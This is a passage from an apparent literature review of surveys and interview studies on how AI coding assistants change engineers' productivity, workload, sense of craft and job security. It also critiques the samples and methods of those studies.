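For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. They recruited through professional networks and asked 33 organisations to pass on the invitation, and nine agreed. Participants therefore came from many employers, though 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand. The first questionnaire had 158 eligible respondents and the second had 101, and 95 people answered both. All of them were using an AI coding assistant at the time.

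Participants rated whether AI made them spend less or more time on six tasks, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). By April 2025, 82% said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more. Reviewing code was the only task with an average rating above the midpoint of 3, at 3.15.

Vella and Blincoe then grouped the tasks into creating code and checking it. The table covers the 88 people who rated every task both times.

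| Average time rating (3 = about the same as without AI) | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating: designing, writing, refactoring | 2.51 | 2.40 |
| Checking: reviewing, testing, debugging | 2.77 | 2.92 |

The gap between the two roughly doubled, the only statistically significant change in the table. Both averages stayed below 3, so engineers thought AI saved them a little time even on checking code. It saved them a lot of time on creating code, but less and less on checking it.

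If engineers spend less time on almost everything, they may simply be finishing more work, which the questionnaire didn't measure. Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the saved hours go into *supervisory engineering work*, which means directing the AI and evaluating and correcting its output. An engineer who reads a suggestion and rejects it may not count that as "reviewing code", which usually means reading a colleague's finished change. One participant described the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". The evidence for this category is written answers, not measured hours, and Vella and Blincoe offer it as an idea for others to test.

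Supervising machines has a poor reputation in other industries. Vella and Blincoe quote a description of monitoring work as "very boring but very responsible". They argue that supervising AI is more active, because engineers decide with each prompt what to hand over. This applies more to the assistants they studied than to an agent that works alone for an hour.

### More productive but more often interrupted

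In both questionnaires, 84% of participants said AI had improved their productivity. They also rated its effect on three parts of their working experience, on a scale where 3 again means no difference.

| Average rating of AI's effect (94 people) | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and usefulness of feedback | 3.73 | 3.95 |
| Mental effort | 3.74 | 3.60 |
| Flow (concentrating without interruption) | 3.54 | 3.36 |

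Higher ratings are better in every row, so a fall in the second row means less relief from mental effort. Only the improvement in feedback was statistically significant. However, the share of people who thought AI had made at least one of the three areas worse rose from 14% to 27%, or from about 13 people to 25. People complained most often about flow. One participant spent less time "in the zone" because they kept switching to something else while the AI produced code.

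Vella and Blincoe call this a "productivity-experience paradox". The name is a little strong, since in April the average engineer still thought AI helped them concentrate, though less than before. But the result is a reason not to treat productivity as a sign of empowerment. Engineers' ratings of their productivity held steady while a growing minority found the work more disruptive, and people whose experience improved over the six months were no more likely than others to report a gain in productivity.

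Heavy use of AI can also lower an engineer's standing. When reviewing code by colleagues who rely on AI, one participant trusted them "much less" to know what the code did. An engineer could therefore produce more with AI but seem less expert to reviewers.

The questionnaires also covered engineers' confidence in their abilities, skill development and the future of the profession. Vella and Blincoe have not yet published those answers, which would be more relevant to the two hypotheses than the ones they have published.

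### The tasks engineers want to keep

In *AI Where It Matters*, Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft developers in July 2025 which tasks fit their sense of who they are. They emailed 8,000 randomly chosen developers, and 1,193 (about 15%) responded. They kept 860 responses after excluding incomplete and careless ones and those from 24 people with no experience of AI tools.

Participants rated tasks on four questions drawn from appraisal theory: whether the task matters, whether it fits their interests and identity, whether they are accountable for the result, and how much effort it takes. They also rated how open they were to AI's help with the task and how often they used AI for it. The table gives the share who agreed that a task fitted their identity.

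| Task | Share who identify with it |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 97% |
| System design | 91% |
| Code review | 77% |
| Debugging | 73% |
| Mentoring and onboarding | 70% |
| Testing | 59% |
| Documentation | 31% |

Together with Vella and Blincoe's results, these figures suggest a problem. AI saves the most time on writing code, which almost every developer identifies with, and on average saves no time on code review, which fewer identify with. The real gap in identification may be wider, because participants rated only the two or three areas closest to their own work. The 77% for code review therefore comes from people who already do a lot of quality work.

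Developers gladly gave up chores such as boilerplate and test cases, which one described as code "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write". Others wanted to keep programming itself. One objected to AI writing code, saying "That's the part I enjoy and is the core of my work". Another would not delegate the final review of a change, because "my approval puts my name on it". Many also wanted to keep mentoring, since it builds relationships and teaches the mentor too.

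When two tasks were otherwise alike, developers were slightly less open to AI's help with the one they identified with more, yet they used AI on it slightly more. Choudhuri and colleagues attribute this to developers protecting their ownership of such work while using AI to get better at it. Some developers may also use AI on tasks they would rather do by hand because a deadline or a manager leaves them little choice. Developers who use AI to improve would probably feel empowered and those pushed into using it would probably feel threatened, but the two groups would look the same in the data.

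### What developers can do now that they couldn't before

In August 2026, a similar team ran a follow-up at Microsoft, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026). They invited 4,000 developers and asked whether AI now let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. They received 355 responses (8.9%) and analysed 331.

| What the answer described | Share | People |
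|---|---|---|
| Familiar work, done faster | 45.0% | 149 |
| Work previously out of reach or not worth the effort | 36.9% | 122 |
| New kinds of work that exist because of AI | 12.4% | 41 |
| Nothing specific | 5.7% | 19 |

Nearly half of the developers described something they could already do. One wrote that they could do all their current work without AI, only more slowly. Working faster isn't a new ability, though it might still make someone feel more capable.

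Two thirds of the answers in the second row were about work beyond the developer's own skill, knowledge or capacity. A developer who had been limited to the back end, the part of a system that users don't see, could now build a whole feature. Another no longer had to depend on colleagues who knew databases and data science. The remaining third described jobs that had never been worth the time. One developer spent an hour writing a script to make updates that would have taken 80 hours by hand, and that they would otherwise never have made.

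The 41 people in the third row directed agents, set the standards that an agent's work must meet, or built tools for agents to use. A developer on one team, where AI wrote more than 90% of the code, described the team as "a protective layer". The share of developers who supervise agents may be larger than the table shows, because the question was about new abilities, and someone who spends all day checking an agent's work may not regard that as one.

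AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google proposed themes and then labelled every answer, and two of the researchers approved the list of themes. A researcher labelled 50 answers without seeing the models' labels, and the two sets of labels agreed closely, so the percentages are probably a fair summary of what people wrote.

Choudhuri and colleagues also warn about the *hollow orchestrator*, a developer who keeps the title but can no longer follow the work they approve. The danger is that AI writes more code each month while the developer writes less and so stops building the judgment needed to check it. One participant feared overlooking more of AI's mistakes "as my own domain knowledge gets stale". But the researchers had asked only what developers had gained, so their survey can't show how many are becoming hollow orchestrators. Much of their case comes from other research, including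 a year-long study of clinicians whose expert judgment dulled as they relied on an AI system to plan treatments.

As a remedy, they propose that developers both learn from AI and teach it, by writing down what they know as instructions, tests and examples. They acknowledge that developers would then be training systems that might replace them, but argue that writing knowledge down sharpens developers' own judgment and preserves that knowledge for colleagues. They think this matters more now that juniors do less of the routine work through which people used to become experts.

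Ruth might not find this reassuring, because if she writes down everything she knows about the payment system, the agent will make fewer mistakes and a less experienced engineer could supervise it. In Autor and Thompson's terms, she would have lowered the expertise her own job requires. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who owns such records, or whether engineers may take them to a new employer.

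### How attitudes change as skill grows

The August survey covered a single point in time, while *The AI-Native Developer* (Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2026) tries to describe how developers' attitudes change as they become more skilled with AI. The article, published in the magazine ACM Queue, draws on surveys of 484 and 860 developers and interviews with 22 people who were already fluent with AI.

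Many of the more than 1,300 survey answers aren't new evidence, since 860 of them match the Microsoft sample from July 2025. The 22 interviews also appear to be the ones that GitHub published in 2025, since Eirini Kalliamvakou led that research and is one of the article's four authors.

According to the article, developers spend about 14% of their week writing code, which is less than six hours out of 40, and almost as much time in meetings. If AI wrote all the code, an engineer would still have more than 34 hours of other work, so the threat to the job is smaller than it looks. AI may pose a much larger threat to engineers' identity, because 97% of the Microsoft developers identified with writing code.

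The article also describes developers using AI more while spending less time on work they find meaningful. That claim is unsettled, because heavier AI users in DORA's 2025 survey spent a larger share of their time on work they considered valuable.

Houck, in *The AI-native developer*, a newsletter summary by another of the four authors, describes four stages that the interviewees went through.

| Stage | How the developer uses AI |
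|---|---|
| Sceptic | Tries suggestions, finds that they interrupt the work and create more of it |
| Explorer | Gets quick wins, such as an explanation of a puzzling error |
| Collaborator | Works with AI from the start and expects to go back and forth |
| Strategist | Runs several agents at once, sets their goals and checks the results |

Houck reports that the sceptics moved past their doubts out of urgency rather than because they were persuaded. One of them concluded that developers must "embrace the AI, or you get out of your career". By the last stage, interviewees expected AI to write 90% to 100% of code within two years, and the prospect energised them. Fear of being left behind had made them learn the tools, which eased the fear. The replacement hypothesis therefore seems to describe how they felt at first, and the empowerment hypothesis how they felt by the end.

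That sequence is plausible, but the researchers did not observe it as it happened. Each person described it once, afterwards, and the researchers had recruited only people for whom it had ended well. GitHub reports that 14% of the 22, or three people, had five years' experience or less, so the stages reveal little about how junior engineers fare. Vella and Blincoe did follow engineers over time, and the share who found AI disruptive grew over six months. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since an engineer can be hopeful about the profession and still find AI disruptive day to day. But their study gives no sign that engineers simply become happier with practice.

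Even the strategists had doubts. According to Houck, mid-career engineers were unsure whether they had become better engineers or "just better at prompting". Someone who isn't sure the skill they are gaining is worth much would find it hard to feel more valuable.

### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier.

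These figures are approximate, because people answering Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, chose from bands such as "20-40%". If Anthropic used the middle of each band to calculate the averages, the 59% could be anything from 49% to 69%. Respondents also gave the figures for a year earlier from memory, on the same form as the current ones, which may have exaggerated the difference. The direction of the change is still hardly in doubt, because the ranges for the two years don't overlap.

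The same caution applies to the finding that 27% of the work done with Claude would not have happened otherwise. The lowest option was 0–20%, so an engineer with no such work would have counted as 10%.

Many engineers had begun working outside their speciality. One who used to be "scared to touch stuff" in unfamiliar areas now worked on several parts of a system. Engineers also took on neglected repairs and made several attempts at a problem at the same time. Yet more than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, so most were closely supervising Claude.

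Anthropic reports that, on average, the engineers would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. This implies, though Anthropic doesn't point it out, that they would have enjoyed the other 56%, or somewhere between 46% and 66% given the width of the bands. Using Claude on a task doesn't mean handing over all of it, but these engineers were clearly not handing over only chores.

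In the interviews, some engineers feared losing the deeper skills they need to write code and to criticise Claude's. One senior engineer noticed that "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often", which is the loss of contact one would expect from self-determination theory. Another engineer was optimistic about the short term but thought that in the long term "AI will end up doing everything and make me and many others irrelevant".

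Anthropic attributes these views to "some" of its employees. Its survey had no question about job security or feeling valued, so it can't show how many staff hold them. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, was less restrained and put a quotation about working oneself out of a job in the headline, although Anthropic had reported "both hope and concern".

Anthropic's engineers are also unusual in that, as the company acknowledges, they have early access to the best tools and work in a fairly stable field. They can probably find another job more easily than most, so their worries about becoming irrelevant are more likely to be about the profession's future than their own immediate income. Their view of that future may be well informed, or it may reflect the beliefs of a company whose business depends on AI becoming very capable.

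### Who isn't in these studies

| Study | People invited | People analysed | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vella and Blincoe, 2024–25 | Open invitation | 95 (answered twice) | University of Auckland |
| Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025 | 8,000 | 860 | Mainly Microsoft, which sells Copilot |
| Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026 | 4,000 | 331 | Mainly Microsoft, with a university and a developer-research company |
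| Anthropic, 2025 | Internal channels and direct outreach | 132 | Anthropic, which sells Claude |

Results published by a company that sells AI tools aren't necessarily false. Microsoft's researchers reported developers' objections at length and described a bleak future in which engineers approve work they can't understand. But the company chose the questions, and asking what AI has made possible will produce a list of benefits. Anthropic's questionnaire began with the respondent's name, so engineers might have hesitated to tell their employer that its main product makes them feel useless. The results could also be biased toward fear, since engineers' worries about being automated are good publicity for a company that sells automation.

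The low response rates matter more for some results than others. In the 2026 survey, the 163 people who described work that was new or previously out of reach made up 49% of the answers analysed but 4% of the people invited. The share among all 4,000 is probably somewhere in between, because developers with nothing to report had little reason to reply. None of the 331 chose "not at all" when asked how much AI helped them get work done, and it seems unlikely that 4,000 randomly chosen developers would all avoid that answer. By contrast, the 2025 result that developers identify more with writing code than with documentation would probably hold at a higher response rate, since it doesn't depend on how much they like AI.

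Engineers who have left are missing from all four studies. In Vella and Blincoe's study, 63 of the original 158 participants dropped out. The published averages for October 2024 show that the whole group rated AI's effect on feedback, mental effort and flow slightly higher than those who went on to answer twice, so the dropouts had started out slightly happier with AI. But they could have become disillusioned during the winter, and engineers who had already given up on AI could not join the study. As Vella and Blincoe put it, the 84% who felt more productive are 84% of continuing users.

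Company surveys also miss developers who lost their jobs or who resigned because they disliked supervising agents, and they may have felt the most threatened.

### Is a wider range of work the same as feeling more valuable?

Engineers at both Microsoft and Anthropic describe doing things they couldn't do before, but this may not support the empowerment hypothesis, because the same change could make each engineer easier to replace. In a hypothetical team of ten, each engineer has a speciality that nobody else can do. If AI lets each of them do four of the ten kinds of work, spread evenly, four people can do each kind instead of one.

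| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of work each engineer can do | 1 | 4 |
| Engineers who can do each kind of work | 1 | 4 |
| Colleagues who could stand in for an engineer | 0 | 3 |

If AI tools let each engineer on a team of four do the others' work, every engineer becomes more versatile but also gains three possible substitutes. They might all say they feel more capable, yet give a lower rating than before to the Copilot trial's statement "I possess a unique set of technical skills". When one Microsoft developer no longer needs colleagues who know databases, those colleagues lose some of the requests that made them feel needed.

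The example gives all four kinds of work equal weight, which understates the value of depth. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a danger that only someone with experience would notice. If specialists can catch such mistakes and their newly versatile colleagues can't, companies still need the specialists, who may feel more valuable than before.

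Whether engineers credit themselves or the tool also matters. At Anthropic, a backend engineer built a complex user interface with Claude, which astonished the designers. The engineer told them, "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it." The engineer could now do a wider range of work, but credited Claude with the result. Someone else might have been proud of the same interface, having decided what it should do and rejected the versions that didn't work.

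Some of the new work may also matter more to engineers than to their employers. The Microsoft developer who saved 80 hours of manual updates had been leaving those updates undone, and apparently nobody had insisted on them. Doing such neglected work can make an engineer's week more satisfying, but an employer that never thought it worth paying for may not value the engineer more for doing it.

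## Interview studies of engineers' sense of who they are

A rating scale can show that engineers are productive and satisfied, but not whether they still think of the result as their own. To find that out, researchers usually interview engineers for half an hour to an hour and analyse their answers.

Most of these researchers use *thematic analysis*. They read the transcripts, label each relevant passage with a short *code*, and group similar codes into a few themes that answer their question. If an engineer told an interviewer that she only signs things off now, a researcher might code the remark as "approves instead of builds" and later group it with other engineers' remarks under a theme such as loss of craft. Two researchers often code the same passages separately and then settle their differences. The number reported for a theme is how many participants said something that fits it. It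 isn't an estimate of the share of all engineers who feel that way, because the participants volunteered and people talk about what the questions bring to mind. An engineer who never mentions losing his job may be calm about it, or the interviewer may not have asked.

### Five costs at a Danish company

Alami and colleagues interviewed 21 people at a Danish company with about 1,200 employees. The company makes software for public health, taxation and government, where a fault can have legal or safety consequences. It began its AI programme in January 2025 with GitHub Copilot, dropped Copilot after three months because engineers complained about code quality, and moved to Anthropic's Claude tools. Management encouraged projects to experiment with AI but did not require them to use it. It wanted half of its engineers to adopt the tools but had not reached that target a year later.

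Ten of the participants were software engineers, and the others were architects, testers and managers. They had a median of 20 years in the industry, and only one was junior. Alami and colleagues identified five psychological drawbacks of adopting AI in the participants' accounts.

*Accountability anxiety* is the worry of having to answer for work that one can't fully vouch for. A senior engineer had no idea how to connect an app to the notification systems of two kinds of phone. Knowing that Claude would propose a solution took away that stress, but he wondered whether he could stand behind the result. He said that AI "eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong".

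This anxiety increases engineers' mental workload, an effect the researchers call *cognitive load intensification*. Engineers who must answer for the code read it line by line. One said the work would go much faster if they weren't responsible for what the AI produced.

*Uncertainty distress* comes from being unable to plan. What people learn about AI goes out of date before it becomes routine, so they don't know which skills are worth building. One lead architect used his free time to keep up with new models.

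*Craft identity disruption* occurs when AI takes over the activities that people define themselves by. One lead engineer had seen himself as someone who writes code, but came to call himself "a software engineer who prompts an AI and then reads the code".

The fifth downside is a loss of meaning and satisfaction. One senior engineer had worked hard to learn to find his way around a large program quickly and had been proud of that skill, but it no longer mattered much.

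| People who mentioned the cost | Engineers (10) | Architects (3) | Testers (3) | Managers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability anxiety | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heavier mental workload | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty distress | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Craft identity disruption | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of meaning and satisfaction | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Alami and colleagues suggest that people suffer most where AI takes over the activities through which they exercise their expertise. Engineers do this by writing code, so they lose the most. Testers do it by judging code, and one enjoyed having AI point out gaps in her tests. Uncertainty still distressed all three testers, because they struggled to find good uses for AI in their role. The pattern fits the idea that people's reactions depend on what they see as the core of their job, but the researchers call it exploratory because the groups are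 so small.

The tens in the engineers' column are weaker evidence than they look, because a single remark was enough to count, so a passing worry has the same weight as a lasting grief. The interview guide also included questions about people's concerns, the reasons for them and how they felt, but none about what people had gained. The boundaries between the table's categories are loose as well. Alami and colleagues quote the lead engineer's description of himself as evidence for both craft identity disruption and loss of meaning. They quote the architect who gave up his free time in their account of uncertainty distress, although the table shows no architects in that category.

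### What made the costs worse

According to Alami and colleagues, AI itself caused the drawbacks, and conditions at the company made them worse. One was pressure to use more AI. Staff rated their own AI use on a five-level maturity model, from novice to working with agents. Managers saw moving up the levels as progress, and one mentioned a developer who had not written a line of code in a month. A test manager called the measuring "offensive and uncomfortable". She connected it with news of layoffs elsewhere and assumed that colleagues used AI partly out of fear.

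Unclear rules were another condition. After a year, the company still had no complete policy on AI, and some customers prohibited cloud-based tools. A programme manager had heard people say they didn't use AI because they didn't know what was allowed. Because the company prided itself on trusting its staff but gave them no clear rules, each engineer had to decide alone whether a use of AI was safe and legal, and take the blame if it wasn't.

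The company expected people to experiment and share what they learned, which could have reduced the uncertainty. But some kept their experiments to themselves because they feared colleagues' judgment or weren't sure the experiments were allowed. Testers found that most of what others shared didn't apply to them.

A study of one company can't show how much these conditions matter without comparing it with a similar company that has no maturity model. But interviewees did link their distress to how management had introduced AI, which management can change more easily than what the tools do.

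### Costs among people who accept AI

Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI at the company. People who used it less did so mainly because of customers' restrictions, a lack of suitable tasks and the pressure of ordinary work. People at every level of use felt the drawbacks, including the three engineers who had agents carry out work in several steps. One of the three was the lead engineer who now "prompts an AI". He would count as a success in the company's adoption figures, but he starts each day by writing code by hand so that he won't lose the skill.

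The finding that hardly anyone opposed AI is weaker than the finding that its users felt distress. The director of the AI programme forwarded the invitation to the study, knew who took part and was herself one of the 21 participants. An engineer who thought the programme was a mistake might well have stayed away. Her involvement also gave participants a reason to play down their distress, but they described it anyway. Twelve of them later read a 15-page report of the findings and mostly recognised their own experience in it. One engineer said that colleagues had discussed some of these things in corridors and over lunch but had "never openly confronted them".

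To stay in control, participants reviewed the AI's plans and tested its changes. To keep their skills, some wrote code by hand or tried a task themselves before asking AI. To protect their sense of who they were, some rethought their role, and one now saw the job as "delivering software, not delivering code". Others endured the losses without trying to offset them. The lead engineer answered "I don't. I just keep going" when asked how he coped with the extra mental burden.

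Alami and colleagues argue that training or a promise of continued employment may not resolve the disruption to engineers' identity. An engineer can keep all her expertise but have few chances to use it in the way that made her feel like an engineer.

### Russo's six dimensions of displacement

Russo (2026), in *Out of Place in My Own Work*, also interviewed 21 people, but across different organisations. He starts by observing that generative AI makes engineers faster while more and more of them report "feeling less like engineers". He calls this *AI-induced displacement*, a term he develops from the philosophy of technology, and divides it into six dimensions. Most resemble the drawbacks at the Danish company.

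| Russo's dimension | Closest cost in Alami and colleagues' study |
|---|---|
| How engineers justify and adopt AI's solutions | Accountability anxiety |
| Shifts in professional identity | Craft identity disruption |
| Tension with professional and ethical standards | Accountability anxiety, in part |
| Disrupted focus and flow | Heavier mental workload, in part |
| Changes in recognition and collaboration within teams | No close match |
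| Less intrinsic meaning, and doubts about a sustainable career | Loss of meaning, and uncertainty distress in part |

The two studies agree most clearly on identity and meaning. Because Russo's interviewees came from several organisations, the Danish company's maturity model and strict quality rules can't be the only source of the feelings both studies report. But the agreement is limited evidence, because both researchers were looking for what AI disrupts, and neither study includes engineers working without AI, who might also be tired of their jobs.

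The two studies differ on relations between colleagues. Alami and colleagues found that problems with autonomy and competence were more pronounced than those with relatedness, whereas Russo treats recognition and collaboration as a separate dimension. Other engineers have also noticed changes in these relations, including a senior engineer at Anthropic whose junior colleagues came to him with questions less often.

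### Written answers from 26 countries

The technostress survey by de Souza Santos and colleagues reached more people, but it collected short written answers instead of hour-long interviews. The 121 respondents worked in 26 countries, and 102 were software developers or engineers. They were much less experienced than the people at the Danish company, and 75 of the 121 (62%) had five years' experience or less.

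Respondents answered three open questions. The first was about an experience in which AI had made their job "more difficult, frustrating, overwhelming, or stressful". The second was about changes AI had made to their technical work that caused difficulty, pressure, uncertainty or frustration, and the third was about concerns, uncertainty or pressure that AI's growth had created about their future career. In answer to the first, 63 people described software that had become harder to understand, control or maintain, and 59 described extra work, such as correcting the AI's mistakes.

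The answers about careers covered a wider range.

| Theme in the answers about careers | People |
|---|---|
| Insecurity about whether software careers will remain viable | 55 |
| Changing roles and responsibilities | 36 |
| Pressure to keep adapting | 31 |
| AI as an opportunity, not a threat | 29 |
| New pressures and expectations from employers | 25 |
| Doubt about which expertise will keep its value | 24 |
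| Harder to enter the profession and progress in it | 21 |

All three questions asked about problems. Each included a phrase such as "if any", so respondents could say they had none, but the wording didn't prompt them to describe anything good. Even so, 29 people (24%) described AI as an opportunity or as no threat to their career. A neutral question, such as "How has AI changed your prospects?", would probably have produced more of these answers and fewer than the 55 about insecurity. Some of the 29 expected new opportunities, while others only thought that AI couldn't do the important parts of their job.

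The theme counts add up to 221, almost two per person, so some people who saw an opportunity may also have been worried.

These less experienced respondents wrote a good deal about whether they would find work, while the veterans at the Danish company talked more about the work itself. The difference may be due to the questions, but it also makes sense, since a developer with two years' experience has more career ahead and less of an established craft to lose. Yet 22 respondents described having less ownership or control of the software while still being responsible for it, which is close to the Danish engineers' accountability anxiety. One developer expected to still have a job but worried that it might turn into "just reviewing AI code all day".

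### What engineers said in 2023 and 2024

The 11 interviews that Melegati (2026) summarised are from Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn's *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain* (2024). They took place between June and August 2023, about the time of the Microsoft diary trial. The engineers worked for an American company that sells software for monitoring computer systems. Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn describe it as middle-sized, although Melegati calls it large. Six of the engineers were juniors with less than five years' experience, and five were seniors. Three didn't use generative AI.

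Junior engineers liked the speed of ChatGPT but feared that relying on it would keep them from learning. One deliberately tried to solve problems alone first, because going straight to ChatGPT "harms me in the long run". Senior engineers did not feel their competence was threatened. They saw few uses for the tools in their own work and worried instead about juniors adding code they didn't understand. The tools also strained relations between the two groups. Juniors saw seniors as set in their ways, and seniors saw juniors as careless.

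When job losses came up, interviewees tended to see other people as the ones at risk. One junior was concerned "not for myself, but for people who come after me". Seniors mentioned junior jobs and customer support. Schmitt and colleagues interpret this as a way of protecting one's identity, which may help to explain why people in larger surveys worry more about newcomers than about their own jobs. The interviewees may also have judged the risk correctly. The junior reasoned that more experienced people would soon be able to instantly produce the code that beginners used to write. Three years later, *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), based on interviews with eight juniors and six seniors in South Korea, describes a similar shift, in which seniors working with AI now do work that used to go to beginners.

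Engineers could also react differently to the same event. The American company held internal programming contests on generative AI. A junior engineer who used the tools found the contests "cool" and took them as a sign that management was excited, while another junior, who didn't use the tools, felt pressured.

In *Tensions of Occupational Identity and Patterns of Identity Protection*, Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2025) call a later version of the study "preliminary insights", which is fair for 11 interviews at one company. That company told staff not to use ChatGPT for official work, so engineers could protect their skills by using it little. Engineers whose employers expect them to use agents have less choice.

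A year later, most engineers in another set of interviews were still calm about their jobs. Between April and August 2024, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Use AI for Everything*, interviewed 19 software workers in several countries who had used AI tools. Seventeen saw AI as an assistant that improved their work and not as a threat. Four acknowledged that it might replace some of their work in future, so at least two people said both.

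The reasons they gave for being calm are more useful now than the numbers. Twelve said AI was just a tool, seven said software development was too complex for it, four expected it to create new jobs, and three said it wasn't reliable enough to make final decisions. Most of these reasons depended on what ChatGPT and Copilot could do at the time. One senior expert, for example, thought AI would not learn to turn a real problem into an abstract design "in recent years", presumably meaning the next few. An engineer who felt safe for that reason in 2024 would have to reconsider as agents took on more planning, but one who felt safe because banks need people who understand their particular processes would have less reason to. Pan and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, so calm may have been more common in their sample than among engineers in general.

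The fear of losing one's skills seems to have spread from juniors to seniors since 2023, when the seniors Schmitt and colleagues interviewed didn't have it. In *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI*, a master's thesis based on interviews with 12 senior engineers in 2025, Appiah (2026) reports that AI gave them more autonomy, but that fear of losing their skills threatened their sense of competence. Several experienced people at the Danish company were writing code by hand to keep their skills. These studies cover different employers and countries, so the change isn't certain, but it would make sense if the tools had begun to do work that seniors consider their own.

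### Secure, productive and less like an engineer

Together, the interviews suggest that an engineer can expect to keep her job and get more done than before, yet feel less like an engineer. Neither hypothesis covers this reaction. The table lists this loss of craft separately from the fear of losing a job.

| | Feels as much like an engineer as before | Feels less like an engineer |
|---|---|---|
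| Expects to keep the job | An engineer who cares mainly about what customers can do with the product | Ruth, who now approves repairs that she used to make |
| Fears losing the job | Owen, who still enjoys design but whose contract ends in the summer | A junior who only passes instructions to an agent and expects the next model to make that unnecessary |

The empowerment hypothesis doesn't fit Ruth because it implies that a more capable engineer will enjoy the work more. The replacement hypothesis fits her better, since she may feel that her best skill is obsolete, but it also implies that she would feel insecure, and she doesn't.

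Many surveys would miss her reaction, because she would report higher productivity, agree that AI can't replace her and answer "no" to Stack Overflow's question about whether AI threatens her current job. DORA's questions about pride, meaning and ownership of code are more likely to detect it. DORA's 2025 survey does not suggest that the reaction was widespread, but most respondents had never used an agent, and agents take over far more of the work of writing code.

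The interviews don't fully separate the loss of craft from other worries either. At the Danish company, all ten engineers described both craft identity disruption and uncertainty distress. Alami and colleagues stress that this distress isn't simply fear for one's job. One of the three architects is the clearest example of the third reaction. He complained that AI was taking "all the fun parts" and that he was now "just a prompt monkey", though none of the architects counted as distressed by uncertainty or anxious about accountability.

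Experienced engineers with permanent jobs may be the most likely to feel a loss of craft without fearing dismissal. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) compares how engineers perceive programming with and without AI, and the differences are larger for more experienced engineers. According to the paper, the change could affect engineers' enjoyment and sense of belonging, and it is an open question whether they can overcome the "alienation". Experienced engineers with permanent jobs also have less reason than most to fear dismissal.

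Juniors more often seem to feel both. In *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, Srinivasa Desikan (2026) retells a newspaper interview with a junior engineer in San Francisco who had become "basically a proxy to Claude Code". The engineer grieved that a skill that had taken years to build was now available to anyone, and worried that any new model might make the job unnecessary. Srinivasa Desikan argues that AI's effect on engineers depends on their place in the hierarchy, and that the best-known accounts come from people at the top. His evidence is more than four million posts and comments from two online forums, plus conversations with friends and former colleagues. He acknowledges that one of the forums leans towards founders and senior people, so he has less evidence for his argument about juniors.

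Some engineers with secure jobs may leave if they lose their sense of craft. LeadDev's *Engineers grieve a job that no longer exists* (2026) reports that engineers are resigning over identity rather than workload, and that the "craftsmen" who struggle most are early adopters of AI. The claim about early adopters is consistent with the Danish engineers who used agents and missed writing code. The claim about resignations needs more evidence, such as the reasons given by many people who left, because an engineer who resigns after a hard year could sincerely blame either identity or workload.

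### Engineers who find the work more creative

Many engineers, by contrast, say AI has made their work more creative. Most of the experienced AI users GitHub interviewed in 2025 saw AI as reinventing their craft, and Microsoft developers described building whole features they couldn't have built before. Conffab's *Craft in the Time of Agents*, a conference talk summary, describes some engineers who experience AI as a superpower and others who feel grief as it automates parts of their process.

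These accounts would be a serious objection to the third reaction if it were meant to describe everyone, but the two are easier to reconcile if engineers see their craft in different parts of the work. Vella and Blincoe found that AI moves engineers' effort from creating code towards checking it. Engineers who enjoy deciding what a program should do can feel more creative after that shift, because more of their ideas become working software, while those who enjoy writing code have less of it to do. Most developers in the 2025 Microsoft survey identified with both writing code and system design, so they may feel a gain and a loss at once.

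The Danish architect who called himself a prompt monkey was also enthusiastic about AI, because when he wanted to try out an idea he "suddenly had a developer" in his back pocket. A survey that recorded only his complaint or only his enthusiasm would misrepresent him.

The kind of work engineers do may affect how they feel about AI as much as what they enjoy does. The architect was enthusiastic about prototypes, which can fail without much harm. The engineers who worried about vouching for AI's work were responsible for products that hospitals or tax authorities might use. Ruth could happily build a small tool with an agent on Friday afternoon and feel uneasy on Monday about approving its changes to the payment system. If this explanation is right, engineers who start new projects should describe AI as creative more often than engineers with the same skills and tools who maintain old ones.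 None of these interview studies tested this prediction.

The loss could also be temporary, as the early doubts of GitHub's handpicked interviewees were. Alami and colleagues studied the company at only one stage, about a year into the programme, so they can't say whether the engineers who now put up with the loss will get used to it, burn out or leave.
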